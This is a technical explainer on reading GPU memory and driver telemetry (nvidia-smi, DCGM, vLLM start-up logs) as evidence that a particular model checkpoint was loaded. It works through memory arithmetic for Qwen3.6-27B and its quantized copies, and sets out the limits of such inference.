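# GPU memory and driver telemetry as evidence that model weights were loaded

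## What happens on a GPU when a model is loaded, and which programs record it

GPU telemetry is the set of measurements that a graphics processor (GPU) and its driver provide about their own state, including how much memory is in use, which processes hold it, how busy the chip is, and how much data moves between the card and the rest of the machine. Data centers collect it to plan capacity and catch faults. It can also help check a claim that somebody copied and ran an AI model, since large models mostly run on GPUs, and running one changes GPU readings that some program may have saved.

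An investigator checking such a claim needs to know whether anything used the GPU, whether its memory held this model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and whether the model answered anything. Each question needs different evidence. A reading that shows GPU activity establishes that something used the GPU, but a physics simulation would produce the same reading. Memory use close to the model's size is some evidence that the weights were there, though other data of that size would take up the same amount of memory. A model can also sit in memory for a week without receiving a prompt, so proof that it was loaded doesn't prove that it answered anything.

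A job scheduler entry shows that someone requested a GPU and got one, but it doesn't show whether they used it. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs and analyzed ten days in which users submitted 7,399 jobs. Their figures for jobs that reserved a GPU and left it completely idle add up to about 18% of the total. Most of those jobs lasted under a minute, but some held a GPU for more than eight hours.

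### One load, step by step

A checkpoint is a saved file, or set of files, that holds one version of the weights a model learns in training. Its size depends on the number of weights and their precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Qwen-1.8B, whose roughly 1.8 billion weights take up about 3.6 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each, which shrinks the file and the memory it needs. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1 has more weights than Llama-3.1-405B but takes up less storage and loads faster, because its weights are 8-bit and the Llama model's are 16-bit.

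Both papers time what happens between starting a serving program and having a model ready for requests. Kabakibo and colleagues analyzed the steps in the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with 22 models. Yuan and colleagues compared vLLM with a rival, SGLang. Both groups wanted to make startup faster, but an investigator can also use their measurements to learn what should appear in the records, and in what order.

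vLLM first imports its software libraries and reads the model's configuration from a local folder or a remote source such as Hugging Face, the public model repository. This work barely uses the GPU, but a remote query may leave a trace on a machine that the suspect does not control. vLLM then starts a worker process, which creates a CUDA context. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for general computing on its GPUs, and a context is the state that the driver sets up for a process before the process can do anything on the GPU. NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* compares a context to a CPU process. The context has its own address space and contains everything the program does on the GPU, and the system cleans up its resources when the context ends.

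At this point, a new line appears in the process list of nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, showing a process number, a program name and some memory use before any weights have reached the card. In a PyTorch forum thread from 2022, *Nvidia-smi does not drop after empty_cache*, a user loaded AlexNet, a small image model, deleted it, released the memory and still saw 471 MiB listed for the process. PyTorch's own count had peaked at around 234 MiB, so the leftover context was about twice the size of the model. The context goes away only when the process ends. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, a planning guide for users of a US research computing program, puts this overhead at 300 MB to 1 GB per process, including working space for NVIDIA's math libraries. A few hundred megabytes on an otherwise idle card therefore suggests that it holds a context and little else.

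Next the program reads the checkpoint. (A simple script may do this first and create the context only when it first calls the GPU.) In vLLM's default method, the file passes through the machine's ordinary memory, called host memory, on its way to the card. The operating system's disk-read counters can record this step, but a low count does not rule out a load. Linux keeps recently read files in spare host memory, so a second load of the same checkpoint may read almost nothing from disk. Kabakibo and colleagues made most of their measurements in that condition. The weights may also come over the network. *Foundry* (2026) cites a system that loads a trillion-parameter model in under two seconds by direct transfer between machines.

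The weights move from host memory to the GPU, usually over the PCIe bus, the standard connection for expansion cards. The relevant reading is the receive rate, the volume of data arriving at the GPU per second. nvidia-smi reports that rate over the past 20 milliseconds, so checking it once a second covers only 2% of the time. DCGM (NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager), the other common source, samples counters continuously. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the guide to its activity counters, DCGM averages the rate over each interval, so a gigabyte arriving within one second reads as 1 GB/s whether it came steadily or in a burst. An investigator with an unbroken series can multiply rate by time to estimate how many gigabytes the GPU received, which is a useful check on the memory figure. The estimate will run slightly high because DCGM also counts packet headers. Some newer machines connect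 the processor and GPU by a different link, and there the PCIe figure can miss most of the data.

GPU memory, the memory on the card itself (also called VRAM or framebuffer), fills as the data arrives. The nvidia-smi tool shows both the total in use and the amount each process holds. Kabakibo and colleagues found that weights already in host memory took half a second to a second to load for models with two or three billion weights, and nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion. Yuan and colleagues timed the whole loading stage, including disk reads, and got 58 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of about 30 billion weights, in both vLLM and SGLang.

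nvidia-smi does not show the name of the model. NAIRR gives a typical reading from a vLLM process, in which a Python program holds 13,818 MiB of a 16,384 MiB card. The process line contains no other evidence of whether the memory held these weights, and identifying a particular checkpoint from the memory figure requires arithmetic that depends on precision, overhead and the serving program's settings.

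The memory figure then changes again, for a reason unrelated to the weights. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The program keeps intermediate results in GPU memory to avoid the slow work of recomputing them at each step. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. By NAIRR's formula, it needs about half a gigabyte per thousand tokens for typical model dimensions. vLLM reserves the space before any user has typed anything. It runs the model once on dummy input, measures the peak memory use, and gives the cache the rest of the memory available to vLLM. After this step, the total memory in use can reflect the size of the card more than the size of the model.

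The dummy run is the first time the model computes anything. The GPU computes by running programs called kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. vLLM launches kernels during the memory measurement and again in its last startup step, when it records the sequence of GPU operations needed for an answer so that it can replay them faster. For the models that Kabakibo and colleagues tested, each of these steps took between two thirds of a second and one and a half seconds. The activity counters rise sharply during both. A burst of activity just after memory use rises is therefore consistent with a server starting up, and an investigator cannot treat it as evidence that the model answered a request.

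vLLM also leaves something on disk along the way. Between loading the weights and measuring memory it compiles the model into efficient kernels, and it stores the compiled files so that the next start can skip the work. Those files can outlast the process. Kabakibo and colleagues did not look at them as evidence, but their timings suggest what the files could and could not support: Qwen-4B and Qwen-14B, which have 40 layers each, took almost the same time to load from this cache despite their very different sizes. A compiled file probably points to a model's architecture, then, and two sets of weights with the same architecture would be hard to tell apart by it.

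The program can now accept requests. It first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). Both phases run kernels, so the activity counters rise. In vLLM, total memory use barely changes because the program has already allocated space for the KV cache. Other programs may allocate that space as needed, in which case memory use grows slowly during a long conversation.

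Loading a model takes much longer than answering a short request. Yuan and colleagues measured startup times of around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those near 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Once a model was ready, it produced the first token of its reply to a request of length 1,000 in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds. A monitor that takes periodic readings is therefore far more likely to catch a load, and the full memory that follows it, than one short answer.

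### What "GPU utilization" measures

The GPU activity figure most people have seen is the "GPU-Util" percentage in nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's manual for the tool defines it as the percentage of time, over the past sample period, in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". The sample period lasts between one sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, the reference page for the software library that nvidia-smi gets its numbers from, gives the same definition.

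The utilization figure therefore measures how long the GPU was busy, not how much work it did. An A100, a data-center card, has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing. Sheinberg and colleagues ran an endless loop on varying numbers of SMs for 20 seconds and compared the tools; a job that occupies a single SM can still read as 100% utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that kernels that are stalled or waiting on memory also count as running, so a high reading doesn't mean that much got done. This crudeness is partly useful to an investigator, because a counter that responds to the smallest kernel is good at detecting whether anything ran at all, though it is poor evidence of how much ran or what it was.

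Sources disagree about whether the nvidia-smi utilization figure includes time spent copying data. Sheinberg and colleagues write that it also counts time when a copy engine, the hardware that moves data to and from the card, is active. NVIDIA's definition mentions only kernels, as does the description in *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025). If copying counts, moving weights onto the card would raise utilization before the model had computed anything. NVIDIA's wording is the better guide to what the company intends. If a case depends on this, the safe course is to load a model on the same type of card with the same driver and watch the utilization figure.

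The memory utilization percentage in nvidia-smi is the share of time in which something was reading or writing GPU memory, not how full the memory is, so a card full of idle weights can show zero. When the driver starts on a card with error-correcting memory, it scrubs that memory, which NVIDIA warns can produce high utilization readings with no user program involved. Investigators need to rule out scrubbing before treating a spike right after a reboot as evidence that a model was loaded.

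DCGM has finer measures, including SM activity, which is the fraction of time in which an SM had work assigned to it, averaged over all the SMs. A kernel that occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval therefore gives a reading of 20%. Other fields cover traffic to and from GPU memory and the activity of the tensor cores, the units built for the matrix multiplication that language models depend on. Together, these measures can show that the work resembled a neural network's. They are still averages over an interval, and NVIDIA states that they do not identify which kernel caused a value.

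### Which programs keep a record

All of these counters describe the present or the last moment, and somebody has to write them down. Four kinds of software commonly do.

nvidia-smi and the library beneath it, NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library), give a snapshot. By default the tool prints one reading and exits. It can repeat at a chosen interval and write to a file, and NAIRR's guide includes a one-line command that saves the process number, program name and memory of every GPU process once a second. If someone had a command like that running, the file is close to ideal evidence of a load. If nobody did, nvidia-smi can show an investigator what is on the card today and nothing about last week.

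In accounting mode, the driver keeps a short summary of each GPU process, including its peak memory and the share of its lifetime during which kernels ran. An administrator can read the summary after the process ends, but the summaries disappear when the driver unloads. NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics* lists the mode as disabled by default.

DCGM usually runs as a background service across many machines. NVIDIA describes two ways to read its data, a command-line tool called dcgmi and the DCGM Exporter, which sends the readings to a cluster's monitoring system. DCGM reads the activity counters once per second by default and at most ten times per second. It loads the module that collects them only when someone first requests one. How long the readings are kept depends on the system that receives them.

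The last of the four records is the serving program's own log, the only one that lists models and requests rather than megabytes and percentages. vLLM prints a message when startup is complete, and Kabakibo and colleagues took the timings for their prediction model from its logs. Such a log normally includes the name or path of the model the operator specified, and with the right settings it may list requests. It is also a plain text file written by the program under investigation. A name in it shows what someone called the model, which may not match the weights in the folder.

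These recorders must be running when the model is loaded, and many cases depend on whether they were. Creating a CUDA context leaves no lasting entry by itself. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't state this, but it supports the inference well. The CUDA guide describes how a program creates, uses and destroys a context, with automatic cleanup at the end, and mentions no log. The process list in nvidia-smi shows only processes currently on the card. Accounting stays off until an administrator turns it on.

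The nvidia-smi tool has an event-log command that displays events since the driver loaded, but the command's short description in NVIDIA's manual does not list the events. On Linux the driver unloads when the last program using it exits, unless the administrator has set it to persist, so the output may not go back far. Someone who reaches a machine while it is still running should save that output before restarting anything.

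The operating system may also hold a trace. Linux represents each NVIDIA card as a device file, such as /dev/nvidia0, and its audit system can log every process that opens a given file or every launch of a given program, but only if an administrator wrote a rule for it beforehand. Each entry gives a time, a process and a user account, which is more than nvidia-smi can provide after the fact. The entry does not show whether the process loaded a model or only checked the card's status, because nvidia-smi opens the same device files.

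## Matching memory use to a checkpoint: a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB GPU

A memory figure is easiest to interpret when the program takes only the memory it needs. A short script built on PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library usually works this way: it copies the weights to the card, then takes more memory as the conversation grows. (vLLM claims most of the card in advance, so its total reveals much less about the model.) For a script like this, the figure in nvidia-smi is roughly a sum:

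reported memory ≈ (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8) + CUDA context + KV cache + working buffers + allocator slack

Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. Working buffers hold temporary results while the model computes. Allocator slack is memory that PyTorch no longer uses but keeps for reuse instead of returning it to the driver.

In a test from the NAIRR guide, a script ran GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on a laptop graphics card. The model's data peaked at 1.53 GB, PyTorch held 1.67 GB, and nvidia-smi showed 1.8 GB. PyTorch's slack was therefore 0.14 GB, and the context and libraries took about 0.13 GB. That 0.13 GB is less than half the 300 MB that the guide gives as the minimum overhead, so an investigator should measure overhead on the type of card in question rather than rely on a general figure.

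### The sum for Qwen3.6-27B

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, is a good example because many people have published compressed copies of it, with their sizes. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. nvidia-smi reports memory in MiB (1,048,576 bytes), so it would show about 51,500 MiB (50.3 GiB) for the weights.

But the parameter count in the model's name is rounded. Lna-Lab's *Qwen3.6-27B-NVFP4 Model Card*, which describes one of the compressed copies, gives the original's size as 55.6 GB. At two bytes per weight, that is 27.8 billion parameters, and Qwen's own page lists 28 billion. The weights need 51.8 GiB, about 1.5 GiB more than 27 billion parameters would need. When available, the file size is a better starting point than the name.

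The KV cache depends on the model's design. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, which reproduces Qwen's description of the model, gives the dimensions. Only 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 48 use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a small store of fixed size. Each of the 16 layers has four key-value heads of 256 numbers, and the cache stores both a key and a value, so at 16 bits each token needs

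16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB.

A thousand tokens take up 66 MB, about an eighth of what NAIRR's formula gives for typical dimensions. The longest text the unmodified model accepts, 262,144 tokens, takes up 16 GiB. A measurement by Lna-Lab supports this arithmetic. With an 8-bit cache, which should halve the requirement to 8 GiB, there was room for 7.91 full-length conversations in 64.79 GiB, or 8.2 GiB each.

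On an 80 GB card, memory use should be 52 to 53 GiB just after the 16-bit model loads. A 10,000-token conversation adds 0.6 GiB, and a full-length one brings the total to about 69 GiB. Because the same weights can produce any figure in between, a reading taken soon after the load and before any long conversation is the most useful. If the record also has an earlier reading, from when the process held only its GPU context, the investigator can subtract it instead of estimating the context's size.

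Quantized copies are harder to predict. At 8 bits the formula gives 27 GB, and AlexAtomic's *qwen36 27b GGUF* lists an 8-bit file of 28.6 GB. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. At 4 bits the formula gives 13.5 GB, but every 4-bit file in the table below is larger. mradermacher's *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF* offers 23 versions of the model, from 7.2 GB to 22.2 GB. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-27B-NVFP4* (2026) describes a 4-bit version that shrinks the model only about 2.5 times, which works out to about 22 GB.

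| Version | Nominal bits | Formula, 27 billion parameters (GB) | Published size (GB) | Published size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, per Lna-Lab | 16 | 54 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| Q8_0, AlexAtomic | 8 | 27 | 28.6 | 26.6 |
| Q6_K, mradermacher | 6 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA | 4 | 13.5 | about 22 | about 21 |
| NVFP4, Lna-Lab | 4 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Q4_K_M, mradermacher | 4 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
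| Q4_0, mradermacher | 4 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 14.5 |

The formula is 3% too low at 16 bits and as much as 40% too low at 4 bits. NVIDIA's 4-bit version and mradermacher's 6-bit version are nearly the same size, so even an investigator who knows the model can't always determine its precision from the memory figure.

### Running the sum backwards

An investigator usually starts from the memory figure and wants the model. Turned around, the formula is

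parameters = 8 × (reported memory − everything except weights) ÷ bits per weight

The record doesn't contain the precision, so the size of the weights doesn't determine the parameter count. Weights of 54 GB could be 27 billion parameters at 16 bits, 54 billion at 8 bits, or 108 billion at 4 bits.

Uncertainty about the other terms widens each of these answers into a range, and the range is larger at lower precision. If the total is 57 GB and the context, cache and buffers took between 1 and 3 GB, the weights took 54 to 56 GB. That fits 27 to 28 billion parameters at 16 bits, 54 to 56 billion at 8 bits, or 108 to 112 billion at 4 bits.

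The 4-bit range is also wrong, because real 4-bit files use more than 4 bits per weight. The 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6-27B in the table average between about 4.6 and 6.4 bits per weight, counting everything in the file. If other models are similar, 54 to 56 GB of "4-bit" weights could belong to a model with 68 to 97 billion parameters. Every open model in that range belongs on the list.

Small quantized files are even closer in size. Four of mradermacher's versions of the same model are between 15 and 17 GB.

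The KV cache can make two different models use about the same amount of GPU memory. A 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes roughly 29 GB. With 7 GB of cache, which holds a little over 100,000 tokens, its total matches that of a freshly loaded 8-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that Qwen lists at 36 billion parameters.

### Testing one suspect checkpoint

The problem is much easier when the case already names a checkpoint, because the investigator only has to determine whether that file would use 52.5 GiB, rather than which of several hundred models might. The investigator can load the file on the same type of card, with the same driver and software, and take readings at the same points. This replaces guesses about context and buffers with measurements. Loading the file several times shows how much the figure varies between runs, and therefore how close a match must be to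 count as evidence.

Even a close match only supports the hypothesis, and the strength of that support depends on what else runs on the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspect checkpoint would produce a reading within a 1 GiB band nine times out of ten, and that an ordinary job on this machine lands in that band one time in fifty. A match then multiplies the odds by 45. If the odds were 1 to 100 before, they are now 45 to 100, a probability of about 31%. But if the machine's owner runs the public version of the same model every other day, the match multiplies the odds by less than two.

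A mismatch can be much more decisive than a match, but only if the reading is well below the prediction. A reading well above it proves little, because memory can hold other things besides the weights. The complete 16-bit checkpoint takes up 51.8 GiB, so if a continuous record shows that the card never held more than 20 GiB, nobody loaded the whole checkpoint onto that card during that time. The record must be continuous because separate readings would miss a model that was loaded and unloaded between them.

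That result rules out only the 16-bit checkpoint on that one card. A person who copied the checkpoint could have quantized it before running it. The smallest quantized version that mradermacher offers is 7.2 GB (6.7 GiB), so a card whose memory use never exceeded 6 GiB did not hold a complete copy of any of mradermacher's versions. If peak memory use was between 7 and 50 GiB, the investigator can exclude the original file but not a quantized version.

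### Why file sizes depart from the formula

A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a quantized file also stores a scale factor for each group of weights. The program multiplies the stored values by this factor to get usable weights. Smaller groups preserve more accuracy but take more space. In llama.cpp's Q8_0 format, each group of 32 8-bit weights has a 16-bit scale, which brings the total to 8.5 bits per weight. At that rate, AlexAtomic's 28.6 GB file holds 26.9 billion parameters. The original has 0.9 billion more, probably because GGUF puts the part of the model that processes images in a separate file and may leave out other optional parts.

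Many quantized files also leave some layers at full precision. Lna-Lab kept the vision layers and the output layer in BF16, a 16-bit format. The output layer is a table of 248,320 vocabulary entries by 5,120 numbers, or 1.27 billion parameters. The input layer has a table of the same size, also left unquantized. Together the two tables take up 5.1 GB, a quarter of the file. The remaining 24.4 billion weights in the language model take up 13.7 GB, at 4.5 bits each, because NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 four-bit weights. The vision layers add a little under 1 GB, which brings the total to the published 19.7 GB. An investigator who knows the recipe can therefore predict the size of a quantized copy quite well, but a prediction based only on the label "4-bit" could be off by several gigabytes.

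Memory use can also differ from the file size. A program may expand quantized weights to 16 bits when loading them, so a small file takes up as much memory as the original model. It may also skip part of the file. Qwen's instructions, as Unsloth reproduces them, include a vLLM option that leaves out the vision encoder to free memory for the cache.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** Many layers in these models contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. All the experts normally stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Memory use therefore depends on the total number of parameters, while the number active for each token affects how much computing that token requires. Jetson AI Lab's *Qwen3.6 27B* describes the related 35B-A3B model as having 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for any one token. WaveSpeed's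 *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Deployment* gives its memory use at 16 bits as about 70 GB, whereas a calculation from the active parameters would predict 6 GB.

Operators often split a model across several GPUs, so each card holds only part of the weights. Qwen's example commands use eight GPUs, which leaves about 7 GB of weights on each. A page from FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, describes a quantized copy run on four AMD cards with about 7.8 GiB of weights on each, or 31 GiB in total. Someone who looked at only one of those cards could mistake its contents for a 16-bit model of about four billion parameters. An investigator has to add up the memory used on the cards that worked together and subtract a context for each one, so the uncertainty grows with the number of cards. If memory use rises on several cards at the same time and by nearly the same amount, that suggests a split model, but loading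 a full copy onto each card to serve more users produces the same pattern.

Some programs support partial offload, which puts part of a model on the GPU and leaves the rest in the computer's main memory (host memory). Unsloth's copy of the model card recommends one of these programs, KTransformers. Another, llama.cpp, lets the user choose how many layers go on the GPU. With half the layers of a 16.6 GB file on the GPU, the weights there would take roughly 8 GB. With no layers there, the GPU figure would include none of the model. If offload is possible, the GPU figure is a minimum for the model's size, and records of host memory may supply the rest.

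**GB and GiB.** A GB is a billion bytes, and a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, which is 7.4% more. For this model, the sizes in GB and GiB differ by 3.8, which is more than the context and buffers usually use. Someone who read 51.8 GiB as 51.8 GB would calculate 25.9 billion parameters and might rule out the right model. The labels are often wrong. NAIRR's script divides by 2³⁰ and prints "GB", and its sample output shows a card with "16GB" in its name and 16,384 MiB, or 16 GiB, of memory. FriendliAI also hosts an 8-bit derivative of Qwen3.6-27B, and the page gives its size as about 29 GB. That version keeps the output layer and several other parts at 16 bits. Adding up the parts as before gives about 31 GB, or 29 GiB, so the page may use the wrong unit. However, its figure for the 16-bit version, 55 GB, is only right in decimal units.

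### What the reported number includes

The card's total in nvidia-smi and the per-process figures can differ for reasons unrelated to any model.

NVIDIA warns that the driver may reserve a small amount of memory even when nothing is running. Current versions of the tool list reserved and used memory separately, so an investigator should check which of them a saved log contains. Error correction can also reduce the total memory available by several percent on some cards. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a security paper, reports a 6% loss for cards with GDDR memory, the type used in workstations. If a log stores memory use as a percentage, the amount of memory that a figure such as 65% represents depends on which total the software used.

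The per-process figure is normally better for matching because it excludes memory used by other programs. In NAIRR's sample, the card's total and the per-process figure are almost identical, at 13,830 MiB for the card and 13,818 MiB for the vLLM process. On Windows, the per-process figure is not available in the mode designed for graphics (WDDM), because Windows manages the memory rather than the NVIDIA driver. The investigator then has only the total, which includes memory used by the desktop and other programs.

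Managed memory can make the per-process figure far too low. It gives a program one range of addresses that works on both the processor and the GPU, and the driver moves data between them as needed. As Lin and colleagues explain, data moves to the GPU only when the GPU first uses it, and the driver moves inactive data back to host memory when the card is full. In an NVIDIA developer forum thread, *Nvidia-smi shows high global memory usage, but low in the only process*, a user reported a program that should have needed 9 to 10 GB. The card's total memory use was 9.3 GB, but the only process on it showed 1.6 GB. When the user switched to ordinary allocation, the two figures agreed. Another user had had the same question and reported getting no answer from NVIDIA. This is one person's test of one program, but it is easy to repeat, and it gives a good reason to record both figures, since anyone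 with only the per-process log would have ruled out a 9 GB model.

A third complication affects machines where the processor and GPU share memory so closely that the operating system also manages the GPU's memory, as it can on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper systems. NVIDIA says the operating system on such machines typically does not release GPU memory when a process ends, because keeping it improves performance. It may also use GPU memory for other purposes when ordinary memory runs short. Fifty gigabytes in use may therefore be left over from a process that ended an hour ago, or may be ordinary data unrelated to any GPU work. High memory use on these machines does not prove that a model is still loaded, so an investigator also needs the process list.

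### How far published estimates miss

Several websites and guides estimate how much GPU memory a model needs, but their errors are large for an investigator trying to match memory use to a checkpoint.

Spheron, a company that rents GPUs, publishes estimates of the memory needed to run individual models on Hugging Face. At 16-bit precision, it estimates about 40 GB for one 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B, 64 GB for another, and 60 GB for a fine-tuned version called ThinkingCap. All three have essentially the same number of parameters, and the original's 16-bit weights take 55.6 GB. The two higher estimates are reasonable if they include overhead. The 40 GB estimate is 28% below the size of the weights alone, so the model could not run at 16 bits in that much memory.

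The low estimate probably comes from a miscount. A 4-bit file often packs two weights into each stored byte, and Hugging Face counts stored values rather than weights, so it lists NVIDIA's version of this model at 18 billion parameters. Eighteen billion parameters at two bytes each, plus 10% for overhead, come to 39.6 GB. An investigator who looked up a suspect file's parameter count on the same page would make the same mistake.

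NAIRR's rule of thumb, by contrast, overestimates memory use. It allows two bytes per parameter and 1 GB per thousand tokens of context, then adds 15% and a further 1 GB. For the guide's own GPT-2 test, this gives about 3.1 GB, while nvidia-smi showed 1.8 GB. For Qwen3.6-27B with 100,000 tokens of context, it gives about 180 GB, nearly three times the roughly 63 GB calculated from the model's actual dimensions. Most of the excess comes from the cache allowance, which NAIRR calls a conservative upper bound. A high estimate is sensible for people requesting computer time, because a job that runs out of memory fails, but it is as misleading as a low one for identifying a model.

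These tools also work in the opposite direction from an investigator. They predict memory use from a known model, precision and context length, which gives one answer. The investigator has to infer the model from the memory use, so any error in the estimator leaves a range of possible models. At 55.6 GB, an estimator accurate to within 10% can be off by 5.6 GB. That is 2.8 billion parameters in either direction at 16 bits, and about 11 billion at 4 bits.

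### Fine-tuned models

Better arithmetic would narrow most of these ranges, but it can't distinguish a model from its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behavior. It normally changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a 55.6 GB checkpoint would still be 55.6 GB even if every 16-bit value in it changed.

Published copies of Qwen3.6-27B show this. huginnfork's *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B FP8* is an 8-bit copy of the ThinkingCap model, and Hugging Face lists it at 28 billion parameters, the same as the original. Lna-Lab publishes 4-bit copies of several derivatives, including an "abliterated" one, whose weights were edited to stop the model from refusing requests. Whether a copied model still had its refusals may be the most important question in a case, and it cannot be determined from the memory figure. Separate releases can also have the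 same parameter count. bartowski's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* lists the later Qwen3.8-27B at 28 billion parameters too.

Some fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, train a small set of additional weights without changing the base model. If the program keeps these weights separate, they often add only a few hundred megabytes, which is within the uncertainty about how much memory the context and buffers use. Once they are merged into the base model, the result takes up no more memory than the base model itself.

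This limit matters most when a company has privately fine-tuned a public model and believes someone stole the result. The suspect can claim to have run the public model, and the GPU's memory records would look the same either way. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the weight file, its cryptographic hash, or a log of where it came from. Statistics computed from the weights have identified a model's family, but even these were almost identical for fine-tuned versions and their base model.

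## When the server reserves the whole card: reading model size from a vLLM deployment

vLLM reserves most of the card's memory in advance, so the amount in use depends little on the model's size. This undermines the arithmetic so far, which assumes that size affects memory use. With the right settings, a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion will both bring an 80 GB card to about 72 GiB and keep it there. An investigator can still estimate the size of the weights, but only from the short period before vLLM reserves the memory, from its start-up log, or from any settings that a monitoring system saved.

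### How vLLM divides the card

vLLM sizes the KV cache by subtraction. Its budget is the card's memory multiplied by a fraction that the operator can change. The cache gets what remains after the weights and the peak use measured in the start-up trial run, a calculation set out in vLLM's *gpu worker*, the source file for this step:

cache = fraction × card memory − weights − overhead

Overhead is everything else in the budget, including the CUDA context and working buffers. vLLM divides the cache into blocks that each fit a fixed number of tokens, and assigns them to requests as they arrive. It doesn't release idle blocks, as one user complained in the forum thread *vLLM v1 forces me to pre-allocate a huge, non-reclaimable GPU KV cache*. Their server held about 14 GB of weights, 20 GB of cache and 2 to 3 GB of overhead.

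The default fraction has changed. vLLM's documentation for an earlier release gives 0.9, as does Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, which covers a packaged version of the program. vLLM's current documentation gives 1.0, the whole card, for a newer allocation method that the program normally uses on NVIDIA and AMD cards, and 0.92 otherwise. The newer method at first reserves only a range of addresses, then claims physical memory after warm-up, when vLLM can measure how much is free. The block size in vLLM's documentation has also changed, from 16 tokens to 64.

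So the investigator needs to know which version was running. On an 80 GiB card, the difference between a fraction of 0.9 and 1.0 is 8 GiB, more than half the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. The operator may also have set the cache size directly in bytes, in which case vLLM ignores the fraction.

### Why the final total reveals so little

This has puzzled users since vLLM's early days. In *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, someone loaded Vicuna-7B with default settings and saw about 23 GB in use, although seven billion 16-bit weights take 14 GB. A reply confirmed that the difference was the cache.

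A more recent case shows the same thing on two cards. In *Can't figure out why a 4-bit model is using so much VRAM in vLLM*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user split a 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B between a 24 GB card and a 16 GB card. The weights took about 18 GB, but 22 GB and 14 GB were in use on the cards. Another user explained this by multiplying each card's capacity by the fraction in the settings, 0.94, which gives about 23 GB and 15 GB regardless of which model is loaded.

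The final total does set an upper limit on the size of the weights, since the weights on a card can't take up more memory than the process holds. A total that settles near a round fraction of the card and doesn't change with traffic also suggests a server that reserves memory in advance. The total may not match the fraction exactly, though. In another vLLM forum thread, *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage* ("OOM" means out of memory), a user set the fraction to 0.8 on a card with 31.36 GiB, which should have given a budget of 25 GiB, but the process reached 29.98 GiB during start-up and crashed.

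### The step before the cache

Memory use rises in stages, and the first stage is close to the size of the weights. vLLM's documentation for Intel Gaudi, a competitor to NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, includes a log that shows this. After the trial run, 15.46 GiB of the device's 94.62 GiB was in use. The trial run had taken 504 MiB of that, so just under 15 GiB was in use before it. The cache then took 23.73 GiB, bringing the total to 39.2 GiB. An investigator could test a reading from before the cache was allocated against a suspect checkpoint in the usual way, but the final total is more than twice as large as that reading.

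That reading is easy to miss. In the Gaudi log, the end of the trial run and the creation of the cache have the same timestamp, to the second. In the Gemma case, 16 seconds passed between the end of loading and the line giving the cache size, so a monitor that sampled once a minute would probably have recorded an empty card and then a full one.

A longer start-up leaves more time to take a reading, but memory use doesn't necessarily stay level. The user whose server crashed was loading a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights took up 18.47 GiB according to the log. vLLM then spent 93 seconds compiling the model and doing trial runs before it failed while allocating cache memory. By then the process held 11.5 GiB more than the weights, so a reading taken at that point would have overestimated their size by 62%. The best reading is the one just after the first steep rise, before memory use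 grows further.

### The start-up log

The vLLM log gives a more direct measure, in a line that starts with "Model loading took" and reports the memory and seconds that loading used. For the Qwen model, the memory was 18.47 GiB (19.8 GB), which is within the size range of the published 4-bit copies. This figure can include more than the main model. The user had turned on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, so the draft model's weights were also in memory.

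Each worker process logs the size of only the weights it loaded. The line in the Gemma thread reads 13.46 GiB because that worker had 40 of the model's 60 layers, so an investigator who took that figure as the size of the whole model would miss a third of the layers.

The log also lists the memory available for the cache and the number of tokens the cache can hold. These figures and the size of the weights leave little to estimate. But the log is often the first record to be lost, especially if it was only printed to a terminal window, and an investigator may then have to rely on the program's metrics.

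### Working back from the cache blocks

vLLM publishes its metrics on a web page that a monitoring system can read at intervals. Most of them describe traffic. *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint*, a vLLM forum thread, contains an explanation, apparently from the forum's support bot, that no metric breaks GPU memory down into weights, cache and overhead. Two metrics have names that suggest otherwise. The user's page listed process_resident_memory_bytes at about 1.09 GB, which is the server process's use of ordinary memory and has nothing to do with the size of the model on the GPU.

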